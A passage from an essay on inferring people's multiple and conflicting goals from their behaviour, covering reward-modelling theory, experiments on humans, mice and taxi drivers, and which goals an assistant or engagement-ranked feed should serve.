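Dropping continuity allows strict priorities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem that a person who satisfies the other three axioms acts as if she had a list of utilities and used each one only to break ties in those before it. The paper extends this to choices over time and lets each item on the list have its own discount factor. The woman could therefore keep 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work without contradicting herself. But she would always choose whichever came first on her list, so this doesn't describe someone who wants some of each.

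### Adding memory to the state

Pitis's own solution is to let the past matter. Each day, the woman multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor.

| Day | Weight of play | Weight of work | Value of playing | Value of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

Now she plays on the first day and works from then on, as she planned. If we add the weights to the state, an ordinary Markovian reward can express both goals. This takes only one extra number per goal, whereas a full record of 30 days of work or play would have more than a billion possible values.

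The drawback is that the first day's preferences determine her choices forever. Ten days later, the weight of play has fallen so far relative to that of work that a day of play would need a reward of more than 107, instead of 0.5, for her to choose it over work. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* likewise proves that for such sums, if any policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy follows a fixed routine from some step onwards. A person is unlikely to let a plan from her first day at work decide, decades later, that she should never take a day off.

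Pitis agrees that people shouldn't be stuck with old preferences, and suggests resetting the weights every so often or letting the influence of earlier weights fade. Even playing once and then working for 30 days is worth about 3.09 on the first day, which is better than always working, whatever she does afterwards.

An observer who can't see the weights will misread her. Suppose she resets them every 30 days, so that she plays on one day and works on the next 29. Using a noisily rational model with β = 1, the observer would infer that work is better than play by ln 29, or about 3.37, and would treat the day of play as an error with a 1 in 30 chance of happening on any day. In fact, the day of the cycle determines her choice. The observer could discover this if he thought to add the date to the state.

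Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, show how an observer can infer an agent's hidden memory from its behaviour. In one example, an agent has to patrol four rooms in order, so it may leave the same spot in different directions depending on where it has been. If it acts differently in the same place after two histories, its memory must differ between them. Their method collects such pairs of histories and searches for the smallest reward machine that fits them all. They prove that if the observer knows how the agent acts after every history up to some sufficient length, the method finds the true reward machine, apart from differences that never affect the agent's behaviour in that environment.

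The method requires the observer to know a lot about the person. It also requires the memory to have a finite number of states and to change only in response to events the observer can see. This rules out changes of mood that nobody notices, and weights that shrink forever, which would need infinitely many states. Weights that reset every 30 days need only 30 states.

### Which ways of combining goals a Markovian reward can express

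Several goals can be hard to express in one reward function even when they have the same discount factor. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rules for combining such goals. They prove that a Markovian reward can reproduce a rule's ranking of all policies only if some weighted sum of the goals gives the same ranking.

This excludes many sensible rules, except in trivial cases. For example, a person might judge policies by the goal they serve worst, or by how many of her goals reach an acceptable level. She might put one goal strictly first, or pursue one goal as far as she can while keeping another above a minimum.

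The result may seem too demanding for inverse reinforcement learning, because it concerns the ranking of every policy, including those the observed person would never adopt. Skalse and Abate note that for any fixed, deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal, as the greedy planner's reward did for the man in the canteen.

But such a reward can fail when circumstances change. Suppose the woman with two free evenings usually exercises on Tuesdays and sees friends on Thursdays. A reward for exactly those activities on those days fits this routine. One week the gym closes on Tuesday, so she sees her friends then. Under that reward, she would see them again on Thursday, but she goes to the gym because she wants one evening of each.

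Strict priorities cause a similar problem. In any one finite environment, a large enough penalty can have the same effect as a goal that always comes first. If her other rewards vary by at most 10 and her plans differ in their risk of an accident by at least 1 in 80, a penalty of more than 800 will make her choose the safest plan. In a second environment, where the risks can differ by as little as 1 in a million, the penalty has to exceed 10 million. An observer who learned the penalty in the first environment would wrongly predict that she takes small risks in the second.

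Some goals concern what a person is able to do, whether or not she does it. Skalse and Abate give the example of always being able to return to the starting point, and someone might want to be able to go back to her old career. In a known environment, a reward can penalise every state from which return is impossible. But no single reward does this correctly in all environments, because the states that allow a return differ between them.

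Memory can matter even with one goal. Skalse and Abate consider someone who prefers a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Whether she should take a gamble may depend on how much she already has. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markovian rewards can rank all possible histories the same way only if one's total always equals the other's multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. So changing the reward for each step can't turn a reward into a cautious version of itself.

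Mertens and colleagues add that a person may need to remember several things at once. They describe workers who handle toxic substances and can be harmed by a large dose in one day, a high total over a month or a high average over years. The usual methods deal with only one of these timescales, and for the longer ones the state has to include the dose so far.

### What would settle the question for people

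If the state includes enough memory, a single reward can describe much of the behaviour that seems to require several. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticises the reward hypothesis but concedes that having many drives doesn't refute it, because a fixed formula can combine them and the state can account for changes in their weights. Its stronger objection is that bodily needs have lethal limits, so a drive works more like a minimum to meet than a quantity to maximise. Meeting several minimums may require a person to randomise, for example by looking for food half the time, and no single reward makes randomising better than every deterministic policy.

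An observer who can add anything to the state can explain any behaviour, and so can one who can add any number of goals. It is more useful to test whether adding a small memory to the state, specified beforehand, predicts what people do in new situations.

One test would be to ask someone like the woman in Pitis's example for a plan and then let her change it. If a single Markovian reward governed her choices, she would have no reason to plan one day of play and then work. If she adds up her goals from scratch each morning, she will make that plan but break it on the second day, whereas if she remembers her earlier weights, she will keep it.

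A broken plan could also come from a bias, and her choices about money can't rule that out, because money serves many goals at once. Measuring her patience for each goal separately would be a better test. With a discount factor of 0.5 per day, she should give up an hour of play today only for more than two hours tomorrow (if each hour is equally enjoyable), and the same should hold if both days are moved a month later. If she is consistent about play alone and about work alone, but changes her mind when they compete, the conflict between them is the likely cause. If she also changes her mind about play alone, a bias is more likely, unless play itself serves several goals.

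The existing evidence is less direct. Jackson and Yariv describe it as mixed, since many people seem consistent in simple laboratory choices, while models with inconsistent preferences explain real saving and exercise well. In their own experiments, people chose on behalf of others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent. People who have to combine impatient and patient interests seem to produce the reversals that the theory predicts, but these participants were combining other people's interests and may treat their own differently.

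## Can the separate goals be recovered from what people do?

Researchers who try to separate a person's goals have to assume something about how she turns goals into actions, and most assume noisy rationality. They can test a method on simulated agents, whose true goals they know, but with real people they need another check. One option is to change what people are trying to do and see whether the inferred goals change in the same way.

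### Three goals at once in a virtual room

*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* reports an experiment of this kind. Twenty-five students wearing headsets walked across a virtual room with a grey path, blue spheres and red cubes. Each student crossed the room four times under each of four instructions: just follow the path, follow it and avoid the cubes, follow it and collect the spheres by walking into them, or do all three. The layout was different every time. Students heard a fanfare or a buzzer when they hit an object that mattered for their task, but they earned no money for doing well.

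The model has a module for the path, one for the cubes and one for the spheres, each with its own reward r and discount factor γ. For each object in the room, the value of a step in some direction is

r × γᵈ

where d is the distance that would be left between the student and the object after the step. (The path counts as a row of small objects.) The model adds up these values, which is only one of the ways modules could combine, and assumes that students choose among 16 directions with noisy rationality. The researchers looked for the rewards and discount factors that made a student's actual steps most probable.

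The table shows the average estimates for students pursuing all three goals, and what those estimates imply for a single object. The rewards are scaled so that their sizes add up to one. A step is about 0.57 metres.

| Module | Reward | Discount factor | Value one step away | Value five steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Cubes | −0.42 | 0.68 | −0.29 | −0.06 |
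| Spheres | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The path and the cubes have rewards of almost the same size, but a cube one step away counts for about three quarters as much as a point on the path, and a cube five steps away counts for only a fifth as much. The low discount factor for cubes may reflect students not looking at a cube until they were close to it, rather than impatience.

To test the model, the researchers fitted it to three of a student's crossings and predicted the direction of each step in the fourth. A random guess would be off by 90 degrees on average.

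| Model | Average error, path only | Average error, all three goals |
|---|---|---|
| One reward (Bayesian IRL) | 53.87° | 51.09° |
| Modules that share a discount factor of 0.99 | 18.19° | 31.63° |
| Modules with rewards set by the instructions | 17.66° | 29.80° |
| Modules with fitted rewards and discount factors | 17.94° | 27.65° |

The one-reward method did far worse than the modules. The number of goals can't be the reason, because the method did just as badly when students had only a path to follow. It had to learn about whole arrangements of objects from roughly 300 steps, while each module dealt with only one kind of object. It also used a fixed discount factor.

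The differences among the modular models are more informative. Sharing a discount factor across goals made almost no difference when students were only following the path, but added 4 degrees to the error when they had three goals. This suggests that separate discount factors are useful when people have several goals. Fitting the rewards helped less. A version that fitted the discount factors but set each reward to 1, −1 or 0 according to the instructions had an error only about 2 degrees larger than the full model's. Much of the model's success therefore came from knowing the students' goals, which the experimenters had assigned.

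The fitted weights carried over to a new combination of goals. The researchers took each student's reward for cubes from the crossings with the path and cubes, and the reward for spheres from those with the path and spheres. For the path, they averaged the rewards from both sets of crossings. After rescaling, the average rewards were 0.41 for the path, −0.42 for cubes and 0.18 for spheres, almost exactly what they found when students pursued all three goals. The discount factors also matched closely. These are averages over 25 students, so the match for any one student may have been worse.

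This is some of the best evidence that separate goals can be recovered from human behaviour, but the goals in this experiment hardly conflicted. Telling students to avoid cubes barely changed how many spheres they collected. The weights of goals that the instructions didn't mention were also unstable, and students tended to steer around cubes even when they only had to follow the path. The researchers suggest this may be a habit from avoiding real obstacles.

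The experimenters also chose the modules themselves. Nearly half of the students' glances were at something other than the path or the objects, so the students may have had other goals. The method includes a penalty that can set the rewards of unhelpful modules to zero, which would let an observer start with a long list of possible goals and shorten it. But with only three modules, the best penalty was close to zero, so the experiment didn't show whether this works for people.

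### Sorting whole trips by intention

Goals that take turns are harder to recover, because the observer doesn't know which goal was active at any time. If the commuter's hurried days come at random, an observer who sees only one choice per day can't distinguish her from an indifferent driver.

Longer trips can solve this problem. Suppose she passes three junctions every morning, and at each one can turn towards the quick road or the river. On hurried days she chooses the quick turn 95% of the time, and on other days 5% of the time. About 86% of her trips will then consist of three turns of the same kind, compared with 25% for a driver who chose at random at every junction. She still makes half her turns in each direction overall, but the turns within a trip now tend to match because she makes them with the same intention.

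Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use this kind of pattern to sort trips. Their method works as follows.

1. Choose a number of intentions and guess a reward function for each.
2. For each trip, calculate the probability that it came from each intention, using the noisy rationality formula for every choice on the trip.
3. Fit each reward function again, giving each trip a weight equal to its probability of having come from that intention.
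4. Repeat the second and third steps.

If both intentions are equally common, a trip with two quick turns and one towards the river has a 95% probability of coming from a hurried day. The method therefore counts it mostly as evidence about what she wants when in a hurry.

In one test, the method sorted 12 simulated paths across a small grid with puddles. Five came from someone who avoided the puddles and seven from someone who ignored them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues allowed for five intentions, but the method found only two distinct ways of behaving, and the other three were copies of these. In this case, allowing too many intentions did no harm. Some paths fitted both kinds of walker, and the method divided these between the two.

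The second test used a driving simulator. One person acted out four kinds of driver, including a safe driver, who avoided collisions and stayed on the road, and a student, who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. The method then had to imitate the student from a new recording. It did better when it had sorted the earlier recordings by intention than when it treated them all as having the same intention or used only the new recording.

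These results show that inference works less well when intentions are mixed together. But the person in the simulator was imitating styles that the researchers had chosen, so the researchers knew roughly how many intentions to look for. The method also assumes that an intention lasts for the whole trip, which lets it learn from turns that go together.

### Switching goals along the way

Someone might set off in a hurry, hear that her meeting has moved, and turn towards the river. To allow for such changes of goal, later models give every step its own intention. A single step reveals very little about intention, so these models have to connect it to the steps around it. In the simplest models, the chance of switching intentions depends only on the present one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lets that chance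 depend on where the agent is, and lets the reward depend on where the agent has just been. Sheng and colleagues use a small neural network that keeps a running summary of everything so far.

Most of the real data for these models come from mice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice roam a maze in the dark overnight. Ke and colleagues used the records of ten thirsty mice, which could get water at one end point of the maze at most once every 90 seconds. The maze has 127 locations, and the records give 238 sequences of 500 steps each.

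Ke and colleagues found three modes, which they called water, home and explore. In the water mode, mice headed for the water port from all over the maze, and visits to the port came near the end of stretches in this mode. Visits to the entrance usually came at the end of stretches in the home mode. The method had no information about where the port or the entrance was, so these patterns are a check on the result. In the explore mode, the inferred reward for a mouse at the port was higher for leaving (1.0) than for staying (0.4), which makes sense if the mouse had just drunk and had to wait for more.

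This check was possible because the researchers had made the mice thirsty and knew where the water was. The explore mode is harder to check. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, exploration took up 90% of the animals' time in the maze and continued even when there was no reward to find. The explore mode covers whatever the mice do when they aren't heading for water or home, so it could contain several goals or none.

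Ke and colleagues also tried their model on mice wandering around an empty arena, using dopamine levels that other researchers had measured. The model divided the mice's behaviour into five modes. In two of them, the correlation between the inferred rewards and changes in dopamine was 0.40 or more, but in the other three it ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. This gives some support to two of the inferred rewards and little to the rest.

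### Why good predictions aren't enough

Simulations show that a model can predict behaviour well and still get the goals wrong. Ke and colleagues simulated an agent that alternated between going home and fetching water from a port that gave water once per visit. Every model with switching goals predicted the agent's moves better than a model with a single reward, but only one recovered the true rewards accurately. That model let the reward depend on the agent's previous location and the chance of switching depend on its present location.

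In a simulation by Sheng and colleagues, an agent heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier. The chance is 15% after one barrier, 30% after two, and so on up to 90%. Their model predicted the agent's moves best because it could keep track of the barriers. But while the agent was pursuing its goal, the model estimated the value of each location to the agent slightly less accurately than a one-reward method did (average error 2.40 versus 2.06). The model was more accurate than that method for the intention to give up (5.60 versus 6.74).

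Predictions are also a poor guide to the number of goals. Ke and colleagues tried two to five modes for the mice in the maze and found that three fitted best. Sheng and colleagues used the same data, but their predictions of new sequences kept improving as they added intentions.

| Number of intentions | Typical probability the model gave to the mouse's actual move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 47% |
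| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 6 | 59% |

They chose three anyway, partly because the gains became smaller after that and partly because they could name three intentions. The extra intentions may describe habits of movement rather than goals. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a mouse's choice at a junction depends partly on its previous turns, and that this dependence is very similar across mice. The gains may also come from the network in Sheng and colleagues' model, which takes in the mouse's current action when it assigns an intention to a step. With more intentions available, it can more easily assign one that fits the action.

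Even an obvious switch may not be a switch between conflicting goals. Sheng and colleagues' model divided recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control into approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. These divisions are sensible, but someone who reaches for a cup, grasps it and carries it to a shelf has only one goal throughout. An observer can learn that two goals conflict only by seeing the person give up some of one to get more of the other.

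Goals can also seem to change when only beliefs do. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for inferring objectives that can switch suddenly or change gradually. For mice hunting crickets, they inferred a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during each hunt. For mice learning a labyrinth with cues, they inferred rewards that changed as learning progressed. The models predicted actions the researchers had held back, and generated long stretches of behaviour with key features of the animals' own. But a mouse that learns what a cue means might want the same things as before, and head for different places because it now knows where they lead.

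### What taxi drivers want from a day's work

Economists have argued for decades about the goals of New York taxi drivers, who want to earn money but also want to go home, and can choose when to stop work. Their hourly earnings vary from day to day. Suppose a driver can earn $20 an hour on a slow day and $25 on a busy one. If she works eight hours on the slow day and ten on the busy one, she earns $410. If she instead goes home each day as soon as she has earned $200, she works ten hours on the slow day and eight on the busy one, and earns $400 for the same 18 hours.

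Economists measure this behaviour with the *elasticity* of hours, the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1%. The elasticity is positive for someone who works longer on busy days, and −1 for someone who always stops at the same income.

Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1996), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cab Drivers*, concluded that drivers set a loose daily income target and stop once they reach it. The published version, *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), reports clearly negative wage elasticities in two of three samples. For inexperienced drivers, the elasticity was negative in all three samples and averaged about −1. These drivers seemed to decide how long to work "one day at a time", instead of working less on slow days and more on busy ones.

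A driver who stops after earning 200 in eight hours may have reached her income target, or she may be tired. If she always earned 25 an hour, no amount of data could distinguish these explanations, because her hours and income would rise together. They can be distinguished when her hourly earnings vary, because on a slow day she gets tired before she has earned 200.

The economist Henry Farber used this to study when drivers stop. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, Farber concludes that the decision depends mainly on how many hours a driver has already worked, and that income so far has only a small effect. Farber also criticises how Camerer and colleagues defined and measured a day's wage. One danger is that they calculated hourly earnings by dividing income by hours. If a driver earns 200 in eight hours but writes down ten, the day seems both longer and less well paid than it was, so errors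 in the records can make the elasticity look negative. (Camerer and colleagues knew of this problem and also made estimates based on what other drivers earned on the same day.)

*New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (2011), by Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng, proposes a way to reconcile the two findings. In their model, a driver has targets for both income and hours, which depend on what she expects of the day. She dislikes missing a target more than she likes beating it by the same amount.

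Suppose that her targets are nine hours and 200 in income, and that she works until she has reached both.

| Day | When she reaches 200 | When she reaches nine hours | When she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, 25 an hour | After 8 hours | After 9 hours | After 9 hours |
| Slow, 20 an hour | After 10 hours | After 9 hours | After 10 hours |

The driver works less on the busy day, as Camerer and colleagues found, but on that day her hours determine when she stops. Crawford and Meng used Farber's own data and divided the days by whether a driver's early earnings were above or below what she could have expected. Only hours had a strong effect on stopping when early earnings were high, and only income did when they were low. Analysing all the days together mixes these patterns, much as pooling the commuter's choices hid both of her preferences.

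These data covered only about 20 drivers. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) analysed a sample of the records of every taxi trip in New York from 2009 to 2013, about 900 million trips according to the blog Decision Science News. Drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they could have predicted the higher earnings. Farber also estimated that only about an eighth of the variation in daily earnings was unexpected. If a driver's target is based on what she expects to earn, it moves with any change she sees coming, so it can affect her response only to the unexpected part.

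The same study illustrates how an observer can leave out a goal. Taxis are hard to find in the rain, and the better explanation is that drivers dislike driving in it, not that they reach an income target sooner and go home. They would reach a target sooner only if they earned more per hour in the rain, and Farber found that they do not.

Farber's data also suggest that targeting a daily income is partly a mistake. New drivers whose hours responded less to earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed learned to work longer when earnings were high. This fits Camerer and colleagues' finding that inexperienced drivers' hours fell the most as earnings rose. If drivers give up income targets as they gain experience, an observer shouldn't infer that they value hitting a target for its own sake.

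Income targets are still part of the debate, however. *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Neil Thakral and Linh Tô, 2021) found that New York drivers are more likely to stop after earning more, but that recent earnings matter much more than those from early in the shift. A driver who stopped because she needed less money after a good day would respond to both in the same way. Thakral and Tô suggest that a driver's target adjusts during the day, but with a delay, so she has time to come to expect an extra $50 earned in the first hour, while the same amount earned in the eighth feels like a gain.

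A target that moves can explain more behaviour than a fixed one, so it is harder to test. Thakral and Tô's version is still testable, because it predicts that the timing of earnings matters as well as the total. I think the dispute as a whole should lower hopes of solving the problem with more data.

 

Economists had a nearly complete record of five years' driving and only a few plausible goals to consider, yet they still disagree about how income affects the decision to stop.

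### When somebody has already listed the goals

Some jobs have stated goals. For example, the operators of the dam on Lake Como in northern Italy have to prevent floods and supply water. Researchers used historical records to infer how the operators had balanced these goals, then calculated the best policy for that trade-off. The calculated policy was close to what the operators had done. Other work on the same dam allows the operators' objectives to change over time.

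A close match shows that the inferred trade-off could have produced the operators' behaviour, but other trade-offs might have produced it too. As with the tenant's choice of flats, the informative cases are those where the goals conflict, such as days when the lake is high and the operators must either keep water for later or make room for rain.

A list of goals is also useful when people compare options directly, as they do in RLHF. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) assume that each option already has a score on every goal and that people are more likely to choose the option with the higher weighted sum of scores, so the observer only has to find the weights. Cherukuri and Lala prove that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of goals, and that halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons.

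The proof requires the options to differ in enough ways. Suppose every option that makes a house one degree warmer also uses one more unit of energy. Someone's choices can then show whether she values a degree more than a unit of energy, but not how many units she would give up for it. To learn that, the observer has to offer her options where a degree of warmth uses a different amount of energy.

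Cherukuri and Lala tested their method on a simulated thermostat user whose weights were 0.3 for saving energy and 0.7 for comfort. On average, the method inferred weights of 0.232 and 0.768. The implied exchange rate is less accurate than the weights. The simulated user would give up 2.3 units of energy savings for one unit of comfort, while the inferred weights imply 3.3. A standard regression that fitted a single set of weights was almost as accurate as their method, so the difficult part may be obtaining the list of goals and the scores. Cherukuri and Lala acknowledge that their method doesn't cover people who put one goal strictly first or whose trade-offs depend on the context.

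### Changing one goal on purpose

Recovery worked best where researchers knew which goals to look for and saw people or animals in situations where those goals required different actions. In the virtual room, researchers could also change the goals by giving new instructions, which is especially useful because it can reveal goals that observation alone would not.

For example, suppose the commuter's employer cancels her morning meeting on a randomly chosen half of her hurried days, so that she is no longer in a hurry on those days. Only a quarter of her days are now hurried, so the share of days she takes the quick road should fall from 50% to about 28%. An indifferent driver's share would stay at 50%. A hundred days in the log would usually be enough to tell the two drivers apart.

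The experiment works only if the observer has already guessed that meetings matter. It also wouldn't show whether she wants to be on time or only fears her employer's reaction, and an assistant would need to know which if she changed jobs. Many goals are also much harder to change than a meeting. An experimenter can ask a student to ignore the blue spheres for one crossing, but can't ask a parent to stop caring about a child for a week to see what else the parent wants.

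## Which goal should an assistant serve when a person's goals conflict?

Even an observer who had recovered all of a person's goals would have to decide which of them to serve. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked became available, perhaps because he denies that smoking is harming him or expects to start again whatever he does. The theory that he values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour well, even in situations he will never face. Yet Steinhardt and Evans think an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments, because he may not value smoking at all.

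They add that this wouldn't be paternalism, since the assistant wouldn't be imposing anyone else's values on Bob. That is right only if Bob rejects smoking. Someone could also say that he prefers to smoke and merely believes he would prefer not to. We can't decide between these descriptions by observing Bob more, unless we also make a normative assumption about which of his goals counts.

### Four ways to choose

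Suppose Bob smokes twenty cigarettes a day and tells his friends he wishes he didn't. He enjoys the first one each morning and hardly notices the rest. On some Sunday nights he throws his packet away, then buys another on Monday.

| What counts | What it implies for Bob |
|---|---|
| What he chooses | Mostly cigarettes |
| What he endorses on reflection | Quitting |
| What he enjoys | Perhaps the first cigarette, but not the other nineteen |
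| What he chooses under all conditions | No answer, because he sometimes throws the packet away |

Economists have traditionally judged what people want by what they choose, which has the advantage that nobody can overrule Bob for his own good. But throwing the packet away is also a choice. It would be odd to decide between his goals by counting the choices that favour each, since he may put more thought into that one act than into the 140 cigarettes he smokes in a week. Some researchers suggest giving more weight to decisions that a person has put more effort into, for example by consulting experts or trying the options first.

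The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug, wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to determine what he does. A willing addict is glad to want the drug. Both take it, so their drug use alone doesn't distinguish them. If an assistant should serve the desires a person endorses, it should help an unwilling Bob quit and leave a willing Bob alone.

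But Bob might say he is happy to smoke only because he denies the risks. The assistant could then ask what he would endorse if he accepted the facts. Nobody can observe what he would endorse, though, and the more the imagined Bob differs from the real one, the more the answer depends on the assistant's guesses.

Enjoyment is easier to measure. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed recording how good people feel from moment to moment and adding up the results. For Bob, the result depends on what smoking is compared with. Suppose his mood, on a scale from 0 to 10, sinks to 4 as the nicotine wears off, and a cigarette lifts it back to 6. Each cigarette then seems to be worth 2 points. But if his mood would stay at 6 all day once he had recovered from quitting, each cigarette only reverses the drop caused by the last one. People also want many things they don't enjoy, as Miriam wanted her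 vaccination.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009. One option counts as better for a person than another only if he never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. The conditions include the time of day, how somebody describes the options, and which option he gets if he does nothing. If Bob picks cigarettes over nicotine gum in the pub but gum over cigarettes at home, neither counts as better for him. If he would always rather pay 10 than 12 for the same packet, paying 10 counts as better, so an assistant could at least save him money. Like incomplete preferences, the rule leaves many pairs of options unranked.

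The rule handles Steinhardt and Evans's original Bob badly, though. If he would smoke in every situation, even when someone offered him a cure, the rule counts smoking as better for him. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding his options, which might exclude Bob's if he is in denial. But then the analyst has to decide which of Bob's choices are mistakes, and much of the rule's appeal was that it avoided that decision.

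### Whether the reflective self should have the last word

Most people would probably judge Bob by what he endorses. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that a desire about desires is still only a desire. It adds one more competing desire to the conflict, and we still need a reason to favour it. We could also ask whether Bob endorses his wish to quit, whether he endorses that endorsement, and so on without end.

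Reflection can also lead people to worse goals. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to report his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He writes a letter to Jim's owner, then tears it up and thinks himself wicked. An assistant that served Huck's considered judgement would have sent the letter. Philosophers use Huck's case to argue that an impulse can be better than the principle a person endorses.

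A milder, everyday example is someone whose parents taught her that rest is laziness. She may endorse working every evening and feel guilty about spending evenings with friends, even though those evenings do her good. What people endorse also depends on who is asking. For example, Bob may sound keener to quit when he is talking to his doctor.

Defenders of reflection can admit that it is sometimes wrong. When Bob reflects, he can consider his craving together with his health, money and family, whereas during a craving he may consider little besides the craving itself. His answer is better evidence if he knows the facts, isn't trying to please anybody, and gives the same answer just after a cigarette as when he badly wants one. Such an answer is a good reason to help him quit, though it doesn't prove that the craving is any less his own.

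How sure the assistant must be also depends on what it plans to do. A contented smoker loses almost nothing if the assistant never suggests cigarettes, because he can still ask for them, but refusing to order them may take away something he wants. The assistant therefore needs much stronger evidence to refuse than to keep quiet.

### Feeds that learn from engagement

Social media feeds are an example of systems that learn mainly from what people choose in the moment. Social media companies rank posts by predicted *engagement*, such as whether a user will reply to a post or linger on it, and treat engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see more posts like it.

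*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after noticing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may hope the host will take the bowl away, just as Thaler's guests were glad to lose the cashews.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item grips the impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, the user moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts what the impulsive self will do.

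Each item is worth v to the reflective self and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, later items are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until an item fails to grip the impulsive self. On average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

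In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted and the second covers the rest. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give the following results.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all gripping | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Gripping half the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
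| As gripping as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Too gripping | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Not gripping, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A company that measured only session length couldn't tell a user who gains 10 from one who gains nothing, because both view ten items. If it kept making its content more gripping, engagement would rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the company can change only p, the content that maximizes engagement always gives the reflective self a net value of zero.

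More gripping items may also be somewhat better. Suppose each increase of 0.1 in p adds 0.08 to v. The net value then peaks at 6, when p is 0.5 and the user views six items. Engagement peaks at nearly 14 items, where the net value is again zero.

The company in this model cares only about its users' welfare, so its mistake comes entirely from how it interprets their behaviour. Real companies also earn money from the time people spend in their apps. The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. If the impulsive self's pleasure counted too, some of the longer sessions would be worth having. Because the reflective self decides whether to open the app, how often people come back should be a better measure of its preferences than how long they stay.

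*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

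Users rated tweets in Twitter's engagement-based feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and they rated the political tweets in the engagement-based feed 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed.

Judged by enjoyment, this feed had mixed results. The engagement-based tweets made readers happier by 0.12 standard deviations, but angrier by 0.27. The tweets also expressed more hostility to the other political side.

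Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but almost all of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

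The differences in people's ratings are small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person. People may not have thought much about their ratings, since they gave them one after another while reading. So the study is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences diverge over politics, but weaker evidence about what people would want from a feed if they thought about it longer.

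### Chatbots that learn from ratings

Chatbots learn partly from what people say they prefer, but a person may rate an answer highly for any of several reasons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when the data don't show the reason, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, the average chance that an answer is preferred to another. With more than two answers, this can produce odd results.

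Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her essay. On 60% of days she wants encouragement and prefers praise to an honest critique. On the other 40% she wants to improve the essay and prefers the critique. We can add a third answer, either a bare list of errors, which she always likes less than the critique, or fawning praise, which she always likes less than plain praise. On days when she wants encouragement, she prefers either kind of praise to both the critique and the list, and on the other days she prefers the critique or the list to both kinds of praise.

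| Answers she compares | Borda count for praise | Borda count for critique | Borda count for the third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and critique | 0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| Both, with a list of errors | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Both, with fawning praise | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

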